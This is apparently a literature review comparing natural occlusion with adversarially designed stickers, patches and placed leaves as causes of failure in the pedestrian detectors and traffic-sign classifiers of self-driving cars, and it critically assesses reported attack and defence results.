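Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the pattern but does not separate the effect of occlusion from other factors any better. *Difficulty-Aware Label-Guided Denoising for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Lee, Baek and Min, 2025) found that uncertainty about depth and about the left and right edges rose with KITTI's difficulty levels, which combine occlusion, distance and cropping by the edge of the image. Uncertainty about the top and bottom edges barely changed. If this also holds for a pedestrian behind a hedge, the detector's uncertainty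 estimates would give little warning of a box that is too short, the error that makes the person seem too far away. Kraus and Dietmayer's result for height suggests that a detector trained on pedestrians can do better.

In *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026), the average 3D position error on KITTI rose from 0.129 to 0.488 as the stated uncertainty increased. Occlusion is one of several possible causes. In two videos in *UncTrack* (2025), uncertainty about the box's corners jumps when something covers the target, but UncTrack is a tracker that follows one chosen object, not a detector.

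A car could use the detector's uncertainty estimate to leave more room around a doubtful box. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector's errors on labelled images to choose margins that should contain the true box at a set rate. On KITTI, fixed margins contained the whole true box 75% of the time and margins scaled by the uncertainty estimate did so 72% of the time, both above the guaranteed minimum of 60%. The scaled margins fitted more closely, with an average IoU of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for the fixed margins.

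That guarantee is an average over all detected objects, so it can hold even when the margins fail for hidden people. People the detector misses have no margin. If 90% of the detected objects are visible, and the margins contain 78% of those but only 20% of the hidden ones, the overall rate is still 72%.

Some inaccurate boxes also come with low uncertainty. In *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested three methods on a lidar detector, and the best marked only 40% of the inaccurate boxes as uncertain. These methods estimate the uncertainty that comes from what the model has not learned. That kind of uncertainty showed no link with occlusion in the pedestrian study, so the methods may be poorly suited to hidden people.

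Lowering a detection's score because its box is uncertain could make the car miss a partly hidden pedestrian. The detector in *DensePed-Lite* subtracts a multiple of the box's variance from the confidence score so that non-maximum suppression prefers well-placed boxes. In the paper's example, only a pedestrian's head is visible, and a detector may classify the pedestrian with high confidence but predict the box with high uncertainty. If the car also applies its confidence threshold to the reduced score, it could discard that detection because the body is hidden. Keeping the confidence score and the variance separate would let the car retain the detection and leave more room around the pedestrian.

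## Stickers and patches designed to defeat detectors, compared with natural obstacles

Researchers have reported failure rates above 80% with crafted stickers and patches, sometimes ones that hide very little of the target. These rates combine the effect of covering the target with the effect of the pattern, so they are a poor guide to how often branches and poles cause failures unless the researchers also tested a plain or random patch of the same size.

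### An average and a worst case

Let $x$ be an image of a target, $o$ a covering object, and $x \oplus o$ the image with that object in front of the target. The loss $L$ is 1 if the detector $f$ misses the target and 0 if it finds it. The risk from natural occlusion is an average over $P$, the distribution of things that happen to stand beside roads:

$$R_{\text{natural}} = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim P}\left[L(f(x \oplus o))\right]$$

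An attacker instead searches a set $S$ of permitted patterns, such as everything printable below a certain size. The pattern has to work from many distances and angles, so the attacker wants the one with the highest average loss over views $t$:

$$R_{\text{crafted}} = \max_{o \in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[L(f(t(x \oplus o)))\right]$$

A detector that natural obstacles rarely fool can still be easy to defeat with a designed sticker. Suppose one random pattern in a thousand makes a detector miss a sign. A car that meets a random pattern has a 0.1% chance of missing the sign, but someone who tries 5,000 patterns has a 99% chance of finding at least one that works. Real searches are far more efficient than random trial.

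Attacks and natural obstacles also differ in the limits on $S$. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) defines an alteration as adversarial if it changes the model's output while a measure of distortion stays below a fixed limit, so that most of the original information survives. Natural obstacles have no such limit. A hedge can hide 95% of a sign, which no sticker in these experiments was meant to do, so a bad natural case can be worse than the best attack.

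Real leaves count as crafted occlusion if someone used a search to choose where to put them on a sign, because the definition doesn't depend on the material.

### Why a small pattern can do more than a large plain one

A plain covering can only remove evidence of the target, while an optimised one can also add evidence against it. For example, a detector might add up contributions from 100 cells, each worth +1 when it shows part of a stop sign, and report a sign if the total is at least 50. A plain grey cover sets the covered cells to zero, so it has to hide 51 of them to prevent detection. If an optimised pattern can push each covered cell to −4, it lowers the total by 5 per cell and needs to cover only 11.

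A random pattern does little better than the grey cover in this example, because some of its pixels push the total up, others push it down, and the effects mostly cancel. The search finds pixels that all push in the same direction. Real detectors combine evidence in less simple ways. A pattern can also disturb the cells over the uncovered part of the target, as can the texture of an ordinary obstacle.

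An attacker can choose both the pattern and the position of a patch. For this reason, Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Out of the Box*, describe a patch as a "maximally difficult" occluder. They tested a standard sign classifier with patches covering at most 1% of the image. A search chose the texture and position separately for each picture. The patches made the classifier misclassify 90% of the signs it had previously classified correctly. However, these were digital edits to close-up pictures, and the search could query the classifier repeatedly, which an attacker could not do with a passing car.

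### The stop-sign experiments of 2017 and 2018

In 2017, Evtimov and colleagues made printed posters and stickers that caused a sign classifier to mislabel real stop signs. Lu, Sibai and colleagues then ran two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same photographs and videos (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, 2017). Both detected the altered signs about as well as unaltered ones.

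Lu's team argued that a detector is harder to fool than a classifier. The classifier was given images cropped close to the sign and shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes most of the variation in size and position. A detector has to locate the sign first, and its boxes are never perfectly centred, so a pattern has to work at many offsets and scales. The team claimed only that nobody had shown such a pattern, not that one was impossible.

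Several of the researchers who made the original signs replied within a year. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) searched for patterns that would hide a stop sign wherever it appeared in the image. They designed the patterns for YOLO v2, then ran Faster R-CNN on the same videos. The table gives the share of video frames in which the detector missed the sign.

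| Alteration | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Two stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

This showed that a printed pattern could fool a detector. It is weaker evidence of how much the pattern itself contributed, because the results include no miss rate for an unaltered sign or for one with plain stickers of the same size. The detectors also used different confidence thresholds. Faster R-CNN discarded anything that scored below 80%, while the paper gives YOLO's threshold as 10% in one passage and 25% in another. Some of the Faster R-CNN misses may therefore be due to its strict threshold rather than the pattern.

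The videos began only 30 feet (9 m) from the sign. Under NIST's assumptions, a car could stop within that distance only at 14 mph or less, so the test covered only the end of a normal approach. Eykholt and colleagues also found that the patterns failed in poor light, at long range and at sharp angles, when the camera could no longer record their details. The stickers stopped working once they began to move out of the frame, even though part of the sign was also moving out of the frame.

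### Random and grey patches as controls

Giloni, Hofman and colleagues (2025) ran the best control, in *DiL*. They pasted patches of 150 by 150 pixels, about 7% of a typical COCO photograph, onto the main object in each image. They made one patch to fool one-stage detectors and another to fool two-stage and multi-stage detectors (multi-stage detectors refine their boxes in several rounds). For comparison, they put random noise in the same place. The table shows how often each patch made a detector miss or mislabel the object.

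| Detectors | Random noise | Patch made for this type | Patch made for the other type |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-stage | 28% | 85% | 66% |
| Two-stage | 20% | 85% | 55% |
| Multi-stage | 28% | 76% | 57% |

Covering the object with noise accounts for at most 20 to 28 percentage points, and the optimised pattern adds another 48 to 65. With about 100 images, each figure has a margin of error of up to ten points, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Giloni and colleagues say the patches transfer poorly between types of detector. Their results seem to support a milder claim, since even a patch made for the wrong type made the detector fail at least twice as often as noise did.

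However, random noise is not a neutral covering. *Detect and Suppress* (2026), a study of robot-control models, reports that a small network trained to recognise one kind of optimised patch also flagged every image with a random-noise patch, but only 6% of those with a white patch and 2% of those with a black one. Noise therefore seems to share something with optimised patterns, at least inside that model, and a plain patch might have done less harm than the 20 to 28% in the table.

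*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2026) used plain grey squares as a control. The squares were placed on half of the people in COCO photographs, with some scattered elsewhere in the images. Each square's sides were half the length of the shorter side of the person's box, which covers about 10% of the box for a standing adult. The grey squares lowered the average precision of YOLOv10 from 0.59 to 0.52. In the simplest series of tests, optimised patches of the same size lowered it by a further 0.10 on average and 0.16 at most. That average includes detectors trained to resist patches, so it understates the effect on ordinary detectors.

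Both controls indicate that a small obstacle with no special pattern does some harm to detection, and that optimizing a pattern to defeat the detector can multiply that harm. An 85% failure rate with a patch is therefore no reason to expect a similar rate with a pole that hides the same area.

### Tests on production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from large brands. Two of the models recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limit signs. The team reproduced three methods of hiding signs, including the one from 2018, and used each method to design patterns against two openly available detectors, because manufacturers keep their own secret. They tested each of the 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern three times, at 5 mph on a sunny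 rooftop car park.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car displayed the correct sign every time. In the other two, both involving the same car, the pattern hid the stop sign in all three runs. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of transfer between detectors.

#### A car that remembers the sign

Wang's team suspected that memory explained part of the difference. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign. The usual tracking software described earlier keeps track of a hidden object for a few seconds at most, whereas these cars appear to store the sign's location until they pass it.

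| Car and sign | Remembers a hidden sign | Patterns that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | no | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop | yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |

Memory cannot fully explain why cars resisted the patterns, because the only car without memory resisted all of them and the only car that failed had it. The patterns' poor transfer to an unfamiliar detector is probably at least as important.

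Memory protects a car from briefly losing a sign it has already recognised. In NIST's slow road drive, a car with this kind of memory should have remembered the stop sign when the detectors briefly lost it behind a person. In the fast drive, and in the simulated approach with the ambulance, the detectors recognised the sign too late, so there was no earlier detection to remember.

Wang and colleagues also worked out how memory changes the odds. Suppose an approach lasts $m$ periods, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and an attack succeeds in each with probability $p$. A hiding attack must succeed every time, and a fake sign only once:

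$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^m, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1-(1-p)^m$$

With $p$ = 0.5 and $m$ = 5, the chances are 3% and 97%. The formula assumes that the periods are independent, but they are not if the same branch or sticker causes the same failure along the whole road, so the true chance of missing a half-hidden sign throughout an approach could be much higher than $p^m$.

A later study, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), describes patterns that look to people like logos or graffiti but that recognition software classifies as road signs. It reports strong results against commercial driving systems, which is consistent with the prediction that fake signs are easier. These patterns don't cover anything, so they have no close equivalent among bushes and poles.

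#### Recognised, but too late

The car tests counted an attack on a stop sign as a failure if the car displayed the sign at any point before passing it. This criterion is reasonable at 5 mph, when a car can stop in less than 3 m, but not at 30 mph. Wang's results for open detectors show why the criterion matters. The table gives the share of frames in which each method hid a stop sign from the detector it was designed for, and the estimated chance of hiding it for the whole approach.

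| Method | 0–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | Whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 42% | 10% | 24% | 65% | 99.9% | 100% | 6.6% |
| SIB (2019) | 85% | 57% | 82% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 45.1% |
| FTE (2022) | 89% | 57% | 14% | 3% | 48% | 75% | 5.2% |

RP2 almost always fails by the measure in the last column, but the detector rarely detected the RP2 sign until it was within 20 m, which is too late for a car at 30 mph on NIST's assumptions. The same may be true of some of the 28 failed combinations in the car tests. The table has no matching figures for an unaltered sign, and the detector paired with RP2 was the old YOLO v2, so some of the misses at long range may be due to the sign's small size in the image.

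### Can DiL tell an obstacle from an attack?

Giloni and colleagues designed DiL, short for "distinctive localization", to raise an alarm when a detector has probably missed something, whatever the cause. Before it outputs boxes, a detector usually estimates how likely each region is to contain any object at all. DiL traces which pixels contributed to this estimate, producing what researchers call a saliency map, and compares the map with the final boxes:

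$$\text{DiL} = \frac{\text{sum of the map outside all boxes}}{\text{sum of the whole map}}$$

The score is close to 0 when nearly all of the evidence for objects lies inside the reported boxes. It rises when the detector responds to a half-hidden person but then drops the box, because much of the map then lies outside the boxes. The researchers tested eight detectors trained on COCO photographs, then trained them on supermarket goods and tested them again. The table shows the mean scores.

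| Images | COCO | Supermarket goods |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Partly hidden objects | 0.50 to 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Objects with an optimised patch | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Kinds of object absent from training | 0.91 | 0.73 |

DiL separates ordinary images from the rest fairly well on average, but it cannot reliably distinguish occlusion from an attack. On COCO, the mean scores for occlusion and patches are nearly equal, and which is higher depends on the detector. YOLOv3 scored 0.59 for realistic occlusion and 0.39 for patches, while YOLOv5 scored 0.60 and 0.67. On the supermarket images, two-stage detectors showed a clear gap, with 0.40 for occlusion and 0.79 for patches, but they also scored 0.76 for unfamiliar objects, so a high score there could mean either a patch or a new product.

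The maps look more distinctive. When an object was partly hidden, the bright area usually lay on the object the detector had missed. When there was a patch, one-stage detectors responded almost only to the patch, and the other detectors responded to everything except the patch. This difference might be enough to classify the cause of a failure, but Giloni's team illustrated it with examples and did not measure how often it holds.

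The occlusion images also favour DiL. The realistic ones were 100 AI-generated pictures, such as a person under a large hat, chosen because detectors usually missed the hidden object. A high score may therefore indicate a missed object more than a hidden one. An alarm for missed objects would be more useful for driving, but it cannot work when the detector has no internal response to the target.

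#### Lowering the threshold when the score is high

Giloni and colleagues also used DiL to adjust the confidence threshold, subtracting 0.2 times the score from the normal value. Averaged over all the COCO detectors, recall rose by 30% (to 0.615) for objects in the realistic occlusion images, by 18% (to 0.571) for objects with patches, and by 7% in ordinary images. Precision stayed above 0.9 in all three cases.

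It is doubtful how much of this gain came from DiL. The team used a different kind of saliency map for this purpose, which gives high scores to almost everything. For one-stage detectors, the means were 0.60 for ordinary images and about 0.70 for both occlusion and patches. At those means, the normal threshold of 0.5 would drop to 0.38 for ordinary images and 0.36 for the others. A fixed threshold of 0.37 might have worked nearly as well, and would be the natural comparison. Either way, accepting weaker detections helped with both problems, especially occlusion.

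### Where the two kinds differ

| | Natural occlusion | Crafted occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Whatever happens to stand in the way | A search for a harmful pattern or position |
| Frequency | Common | Unknown on public roads |
| Area needed | Often around half of a pedestrian or sign | About 1% of the image for some classifiers, 10% of a person for some detectors |
| Change with viewpoint | The hidden part changes as the car moves | The hidden part stays the same, but the pattern loses detail with distance |
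| Effect on other detectors | The same part is hidden from all of them | Often much weaker |
| Usual error | A low score or a miss | Whichever error the attacker chose |
| Physical remedy | Prune or move the obstacle | Clean or replace the sign |

Researchers made all the patterns in these experiments, so the results don't show how often a car would meet one. Natural obstacles can cause more errors overall because they are more common, even if each is less likely to fool the detector. If one sign in 200 were badly overgrown and a car misread a third of those, while one sign in a million had a pattern that always worked, overgrowth would cause more than 1,600 times as many errors. However, an attacker can deliberately place a pattern at the most dangerous junction.

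Stickers and patches can cause different types of error from natural obstacles because their designers search for patterns that produce a chosen result. In Cosgrove's tests on a standard classifier of everyday objects, a single patch caused a misclassification in 92% of cases and one particular wrong answer in 53%. Eykholt and colleagues made stickers that caused YOLO v2 to detect stop signs on a bare wall or cupboard in 25% to 79% of frames. Natural occlusion can also produce a confident wrong answer, but only by accident, as when a few leaves hide the first digit of a speed limit.

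### Do defences against one protect against the other?

Some defenses against natural occlusion also protect against patches. Cosgrove's team tested CompNets, classifiers that earlier researchers had designed to cope with ordinary obstacles. A CompNet checks whether each position in the image is better explained by the expected part of the object or by something else, and ignores the position if something else fits better. On images of everyday objects, a single patch covering up to 10% of the image fooled a standard network in 92% of cases, a network trained on patches in 34%, and a CompNet that had never trained on patches in 8%.

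The result for road signs is less encouraging. The last column of this table is calculated from the published accuracy and attack rates.

| Classifier | Correct without a patch | Correct with a patch on 1% of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 9% |
| Trained on patches | 95.5% | 19% |
| CompNet | 61.7% | 47% |
| CompNet adapted to fine details | 75.9% | 45% |

CompNets confuse speed limit signs because the signs differ only in their digits. Since nearly all signs on a road have no patch, a car would lose far more from the CompNet's lower accuracy on normal signs than it would gain from the protection. Cosgrove and colleagues therefore also combined a CompNet with a standard network, using the CompNet only when the standard network's confidence was below a threshold, normally 0.95. They report that this gave the best compromise. The combination could still fail against a pattern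 that makes the standard network give a wrong answer with high confidence.

Training detectors on optimised patches protects them much less against plain grey squares than the reverse. When Bayer's team tested one series of five detectors trained on patches, average precision with the squares stayed at 0.52. In another series it rose to 0.54. The detectors had apparently learned to cope with those particular patterns more than with missing parts of a person. Bayer and colleagues conclude that this kind of training is not sufficient alone, even against new optimised patches.

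Training on images covered in the worst possible place may be a better compromise. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) trained classifiers for faces and road signs on images with rectangles placed where a search found they did the most harm. The classifiers remained highly accurate with patches covering up to 20% of the image. Rectangles still differ greatly from foliage, as the tests with pasted shapes on real road signs showed.

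Many defences look for the patch itself. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) lists eight defences, of which four detect or outline patches and three others rely on prior knowledge of what patches are like. There is no reason to expect a branch to trigger these defences. They can be narrow even for patches, as with the network that missed nearly all white and black ones. Successfully erasing a patch still leaves part of the target missing from the image, so the detector must also handle ordinary partial occlusion.

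Combining several detectors also helps against patches but not against natural obstacles. Giloni and colleagues compared a Faster R-CNN with an ensemble on the same difficult images. With the ensemble, the miss rate fell from 85% to 60% for objects with patches but rose from 93% to 95% for objects under realistic occlusion. This would be expected if a patch's effect depends on the details of one network, while an obstacle hides the same part of an object from every network. The patch was not made for any of the ensemble's networks, so its poor transfer to them may explain the whole improvement.

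A defence that helps with one problem can make another worse. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) compared nine defences for sign classifiers against printed patches and optimised patterns of shadow and light. Each defence reduced accuracy in at least one case. Compressing the image, for example, raised one network's accuracy on patched signs from 50% to 59% but lowered it on shadowed signs from 61% to 50%. Their own method, which trains the classifier to match written descriptions of each sign, improved accuracy in every case, but by only 2 to 5 percentage points on patched signs from the German collection. None of the tests included a sign behind a branch.

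## Leaves placed on road signs: natural material used deliberately

A leaf on a road sign is crafted occlusion if someone chose its position to make a model fail, even if it looks just like one the wind left there. Etim and Szefer (2024) tested such leaves in *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, where a single well-placed leaf made a sign classifier fail in 10 of 15 combinations of sign and leaf.

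### Five signs and three leaves

Etim and Szefer attacked LISA-CNN, a small network with three convolutional layers that sorts cropped pictures of US road signs into 16 types. They took one picture of each of five signs and digitally added a maple, oak or poplar leaf, rather than placing real leaves on real signs. A program tried the leaf at a grid of positions, eight rotations and several sizes, running the classifier each time. If any placements caused an error, the program kept the one that produced a wrong answer with the highest confidence.

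| Sign | Maple | Oak | Poplar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | pedestrian crossing, 97% | pedestrian crossing, 97% | pedestrian crossing, 97% |
| Pedestrian crossing | signal ahead, 78% | signal ahead, 80% | signal ahead, 82% |
| Turn right | pedestrian crossing, 63% | signal ahead, 42% | added lane, 38% |
| Stop | pedestrian crossing, 59% | correct, 65% | correct, 88% |
| Yield | correct, 70% | correct, 76% | correct, 87% |

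The leaves' colours varied only with the species, so the results cannot separate the effect of colour from that of shape.

The leaves were also large. The program fitted each one into a square with 10% to 50% of the sign's area. On a stop sign 0.75 m wide, those squares would be 22 to 48 cm wide, while many maple, oak and poplar leaves are 10 to 20 cm long. Etim and Szefer do not list the size of the leaf that caused each of the ten errors, so it is unclear whether a leaf of ordinary size would have caused any of them.

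### The same wrong answer under leaves, snow and stickers

The 97% for the merge sign is the highest wrong score the search found, so it is not typical of leaves. It also seems to have little to do with leaves. In a follow-up paper, *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, Etim and Szefer (2025) pasted nine AI-generated patches of snow onto pictures of the same five types of sign. The same classifier misread 43 of the 45 combinations. It misread the merge sign as a pedestrian crossing with all nine patches, again with a score of 96% to 97%.

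In *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, Etim and Szefer (2025) then used plain black or white rectangles. "Pedestrian crossing" was again the most common wrong label, and they could not explain why.

LISA-CNN probably misread the merge sign as a pedestrian crossing sign because both are normally yellow diamonds with a black symbol in the US. An obstacle over the symbol leaves a yellow diamond, and the classifier has no "don't know" output. Its training pictures were spread unevenly across the sign types, so it may default to a common one. The errors on the pedestrian crossing sign fit this explanation, because "signal ahead" (with leaves) and "stop ahead" (with snow) are also yellow diamonds, but the misread stop sign does not. Showing the classifier a blank yellow diamond would test this. If the output were also "pedestrian crossing" with a score of 97%, the leaf probably only hid the symbol.

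No other group appears to have repeated the test with leaves, but some have searched for other natural-looking changes. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated realistic rust, dirt and peeling paint and selected versions that fooled a classifier, succeeding for an average of 91% and 93% of signs in two collections. On classifiers that were not used in the search, the average success rate of the selected images fell to 45–64% in one collection and 28–41% in the other. Leaf placements chosen for LISA-CNN might also work less well on the software in a car.

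In *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*, Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested networks against simulated obstructions, shadows and patches of light. The most resistant networks had a spatial transformer, a component that learns to crop and straighten the sign before the network classifies it.

### Do changed edges explain the errors?

Etim and Szefer also looked for a difference between the leaf pictures that the classifier misclassified and those it classified correctly. They used the Canny edge detector, a standard method, to mark the pixels where brightness changes sharply. They then compared four properties of these edges with those of the uncovered sign: total length, average direction, average brightness of the edge pixels, and centre of gravity. The table gives the average change, with the range in brackets.

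| Change from the uncovered sign | 10 misread pictures | 5 correctly read pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Edge length | 37% (14–71%) | 34% (18–52%) |
| Average direction | 1.1° (0.1–2.5°) | 1.0° (0.3–2.5°) |
| Brightness of edge pixels | 7.5% (0.1–16.4%) | 3.7% (0.8–7.2%) |
| Shift of the centre, in pixels | 4.8 (1.0–10.2) | 7.0 (3.4–9.7) |

Etim and Szefer emphasise brightness, which changed about twice as much in the misread pictures as in the others, and suggest that edge measures could help to detect attacks. The ranges make this doubtful. The classifier misread the picture whose brightness changed least. No cut-off on brightness change sorts more than 10 of the 15 pictures correctly, the same number as labelling every picture "misread". A car would also have no picture of the uncovered sign for comparison.

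Much of the difference in averages comes from comparing different signs. All three merge pictures are in the misread group and all three yield pictures are in the other. The merge sign was much darker at its edges to begin with, so a similar change in brightness is a larger percentage.

The stop sign is the only sign for which one leaf caused an error and others did not. The maple leaf, which caused the error, changed edge length and brightness more than the other two leaves did, but changed the average direction least. Three pictures are too few to establish a pattern.

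The evidence shows at most that the edge changes accompany the errors. A leaf that covers the symbol removes some edges and adds its own, so the edges would change even if the classifier failed only because the symbol was hidden. To separate the effect of the changed edges from the effect of hiding the symbol, researchers could compare a leaf with a smooth patch of the same shape in the same place, or draw only the leaf's outline on the sign, which adds edges while covering almost nothing.

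### What a successful search implies about chance

Suppose that 0.5% of all possible leaf placements make a classifier misread a certain sign. This figure is hypothetical. A leaf that lands at random then causes an error once in 200 times. A search over 40 positions, five sizes and eight rotations tries 1,600 placements. If a share $q$ of placements causes errors and the search tries $N$ of them, its chance of finding at least one is

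$$P_{\text{search}} = 1-(1-q)^N$$

| Share of placements that cause an error | One leaf at random causes an error | Search of 1,600 placements finds an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 80% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 99.97% |
| 10% | 10% | practically certain |

The formula treats placements as independent, but neighbouring placements tend to have the same result. Testing on a fine grid would still reveal any cluster of failures wider than the grid's spacing.

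A successful search is therefore compatible with almost any natural rate. The ten successes in the leaf study show only that some placements were harmful for those pictures, and the share could be 0.1% or 50%. The five failed searches are more informative about chance, because if 1,600 random placements cause no error, the true share is probably below about 0.2%. The yield sign in the test picture was apparently quite safe from a single leaf of these three kinds, at least with this classifier.

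Etim and Szefer stress that an attacker could plausibly blame the wind, which is true for a single leaf but becomes less plausible over many signs. If 0.5% of placements are harmful, chance alone would put harmful leaves on three or more of ten leaf-covered signs in about one of every 70,000 such surveys. Real leaves may tend to stick in certain places, though, so inspectors would first need to know where leaves normally land.

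### Random and searched placements of the same stickers

Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues compared random and deliberately harmful placement of ordinary stickers in *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions*, a 2022 conference paper. They trained 11 networks on German road signs and pasted stickers onto pictures of five types of sign. Up to five stickers at random positions, covering up to 20% of the sign, caused no significant drop in accuracy, averaged over 100 repeats. They then tried each sticker at 100 random positions and kept it at the most harmful one. With two or three stickers placed this way, accuracy on the children crossing sign fell almost to zero.

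They also put stickers chosen by search on real signs and filmed the signs from a moving car, starting 50 m away. The classifiers' accuracy fell from 98–100% to 5% or less on four of the five signs. It stayed at 100% on the stop sign, which has a unique shape and a word spread across its face. A patch with a designed pattern, which covered more of the signs but left their important features visible, lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. For sign classifiers, hiding the right part may matter more than the pattern, so an ordinary leaf could plausibly lower accuracy too.

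A few placements could still be much more harmful than the average for random stickers. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, used a measure that would reveal them. They moved patches across everyday photographs and calculated the share of photographs that a classifier misclassified at more than a given fraction of positions. One patch covering about 5% of the photograph caused an error 39% of the time at a random position, but 84% of photographs had at least one position where it caused an error. These patches had patterns designed to fool classifiers, so the 39% is not an estimate for leaves, but the same measure would work for leaves.

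Chance errors can also be fairly common. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) placed a plain black square at 36 positions on pictures of German signs, covering 8% of the picture each time. A small network misread about 3% of signs with the square at the border and 50% to 59% with it at one of the four central positions. If error rates at the 12 positions in between fell between these values, a randomly placed square would cause an error 9% to 24% of the time, much worse than the result for random stickers. Saxena's network was small and its pictures were only 32 pixels wide, compared with 299 pixels in Bayzidi's tests, so the natural error rate probably depends heavily on the classifier.

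#### Ruling out every placement

For some signs, one can prove that no small leaf can cause an error, so how often leaves naturally land on them does not matter. Saxena and colleagues used PatchCleanser, an existing defence that hides parts of the picture with square masks. Any patch up to a certain size is completely covered by at least one mask, so the picture under that mask is the same with or without the patch. If the classifier reads a sign correctly under all 666 single masks and pairs of masks, no such patch can change the defence's answer.

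A normally trained ResNet-50, a common larger network, met this condition for only 4.8% of signs, but training on masked pictures raised this to 60.0%. The guarantee covers anything that fits in a square with 2.4% of the picture's area, which would be about 13 cm wide on a 0.75 m sign in a close crop. This includes many real leaves, but none as large as those in the leaf study. Accuracy on uncovered signs was lower with the defence, at 93.7%, compared with 99.2% for the normally trained network without it.

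### Measuring the natural rate

To find out how often leaves cause errors on real roads, researchers would need three things.

- **How often leaves stick to signs.** Repeated photographs of the same signs through an autumn would show this, including how long each leaf stays.
- **Where they land and how large they are.** Rain, wind and the sign's frame probably make some positions more common than others.
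- **The share of those placements that cause errors.** This needs a separate measurement for each type of sign and each model, with every failure and success counted.

If one sign in 200 had a leaf on it and 0.5% of those leaves caused an error, a car would misread one sign in 40,000 because of a leaf. Both inputs are invented, so the result could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. Etim and Szefer's program had already tested the classifier over the whole grid, so reporting the share of harmful placements for each leaf size would have taken little extra work.

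The rate per sign would also understate how much the errors cluster, because a harmful leaf could affect every passing car with the same software until the leaf falls off.

### From a cropped picture to a moving car

Etim and Szefer tested one small classifier on five cropped pictures, so their results do not show whether a harmful leaf placement keeps working as a car approaches. Designed patterns mostly failed in the tests on production cars, and a leaf placed using a model other than the car's might do no better.

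*Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* (D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how a detector responds to plain coverings. The researchers fixed printed squares to a stop sign in front of a small, stationary test car running a YOLO detector, and averaged the results over three positions. At 30 cm, the largest white square lowered the average confidence score from 0.78 to 0.51, and the largest black one to 0.55. Designed patches of the same size lowered it to between 0.42 and 0.46. At 60 cm, the black square lowered the score more than any of the designed patches did. At 90 cm, most of the effects nearly disappeared.

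A leaf on a stop sign may lower a detector's confidence score without changing the class it predicts. Signs that differ from one another only in a small symbol are more at risk of being misclassified.
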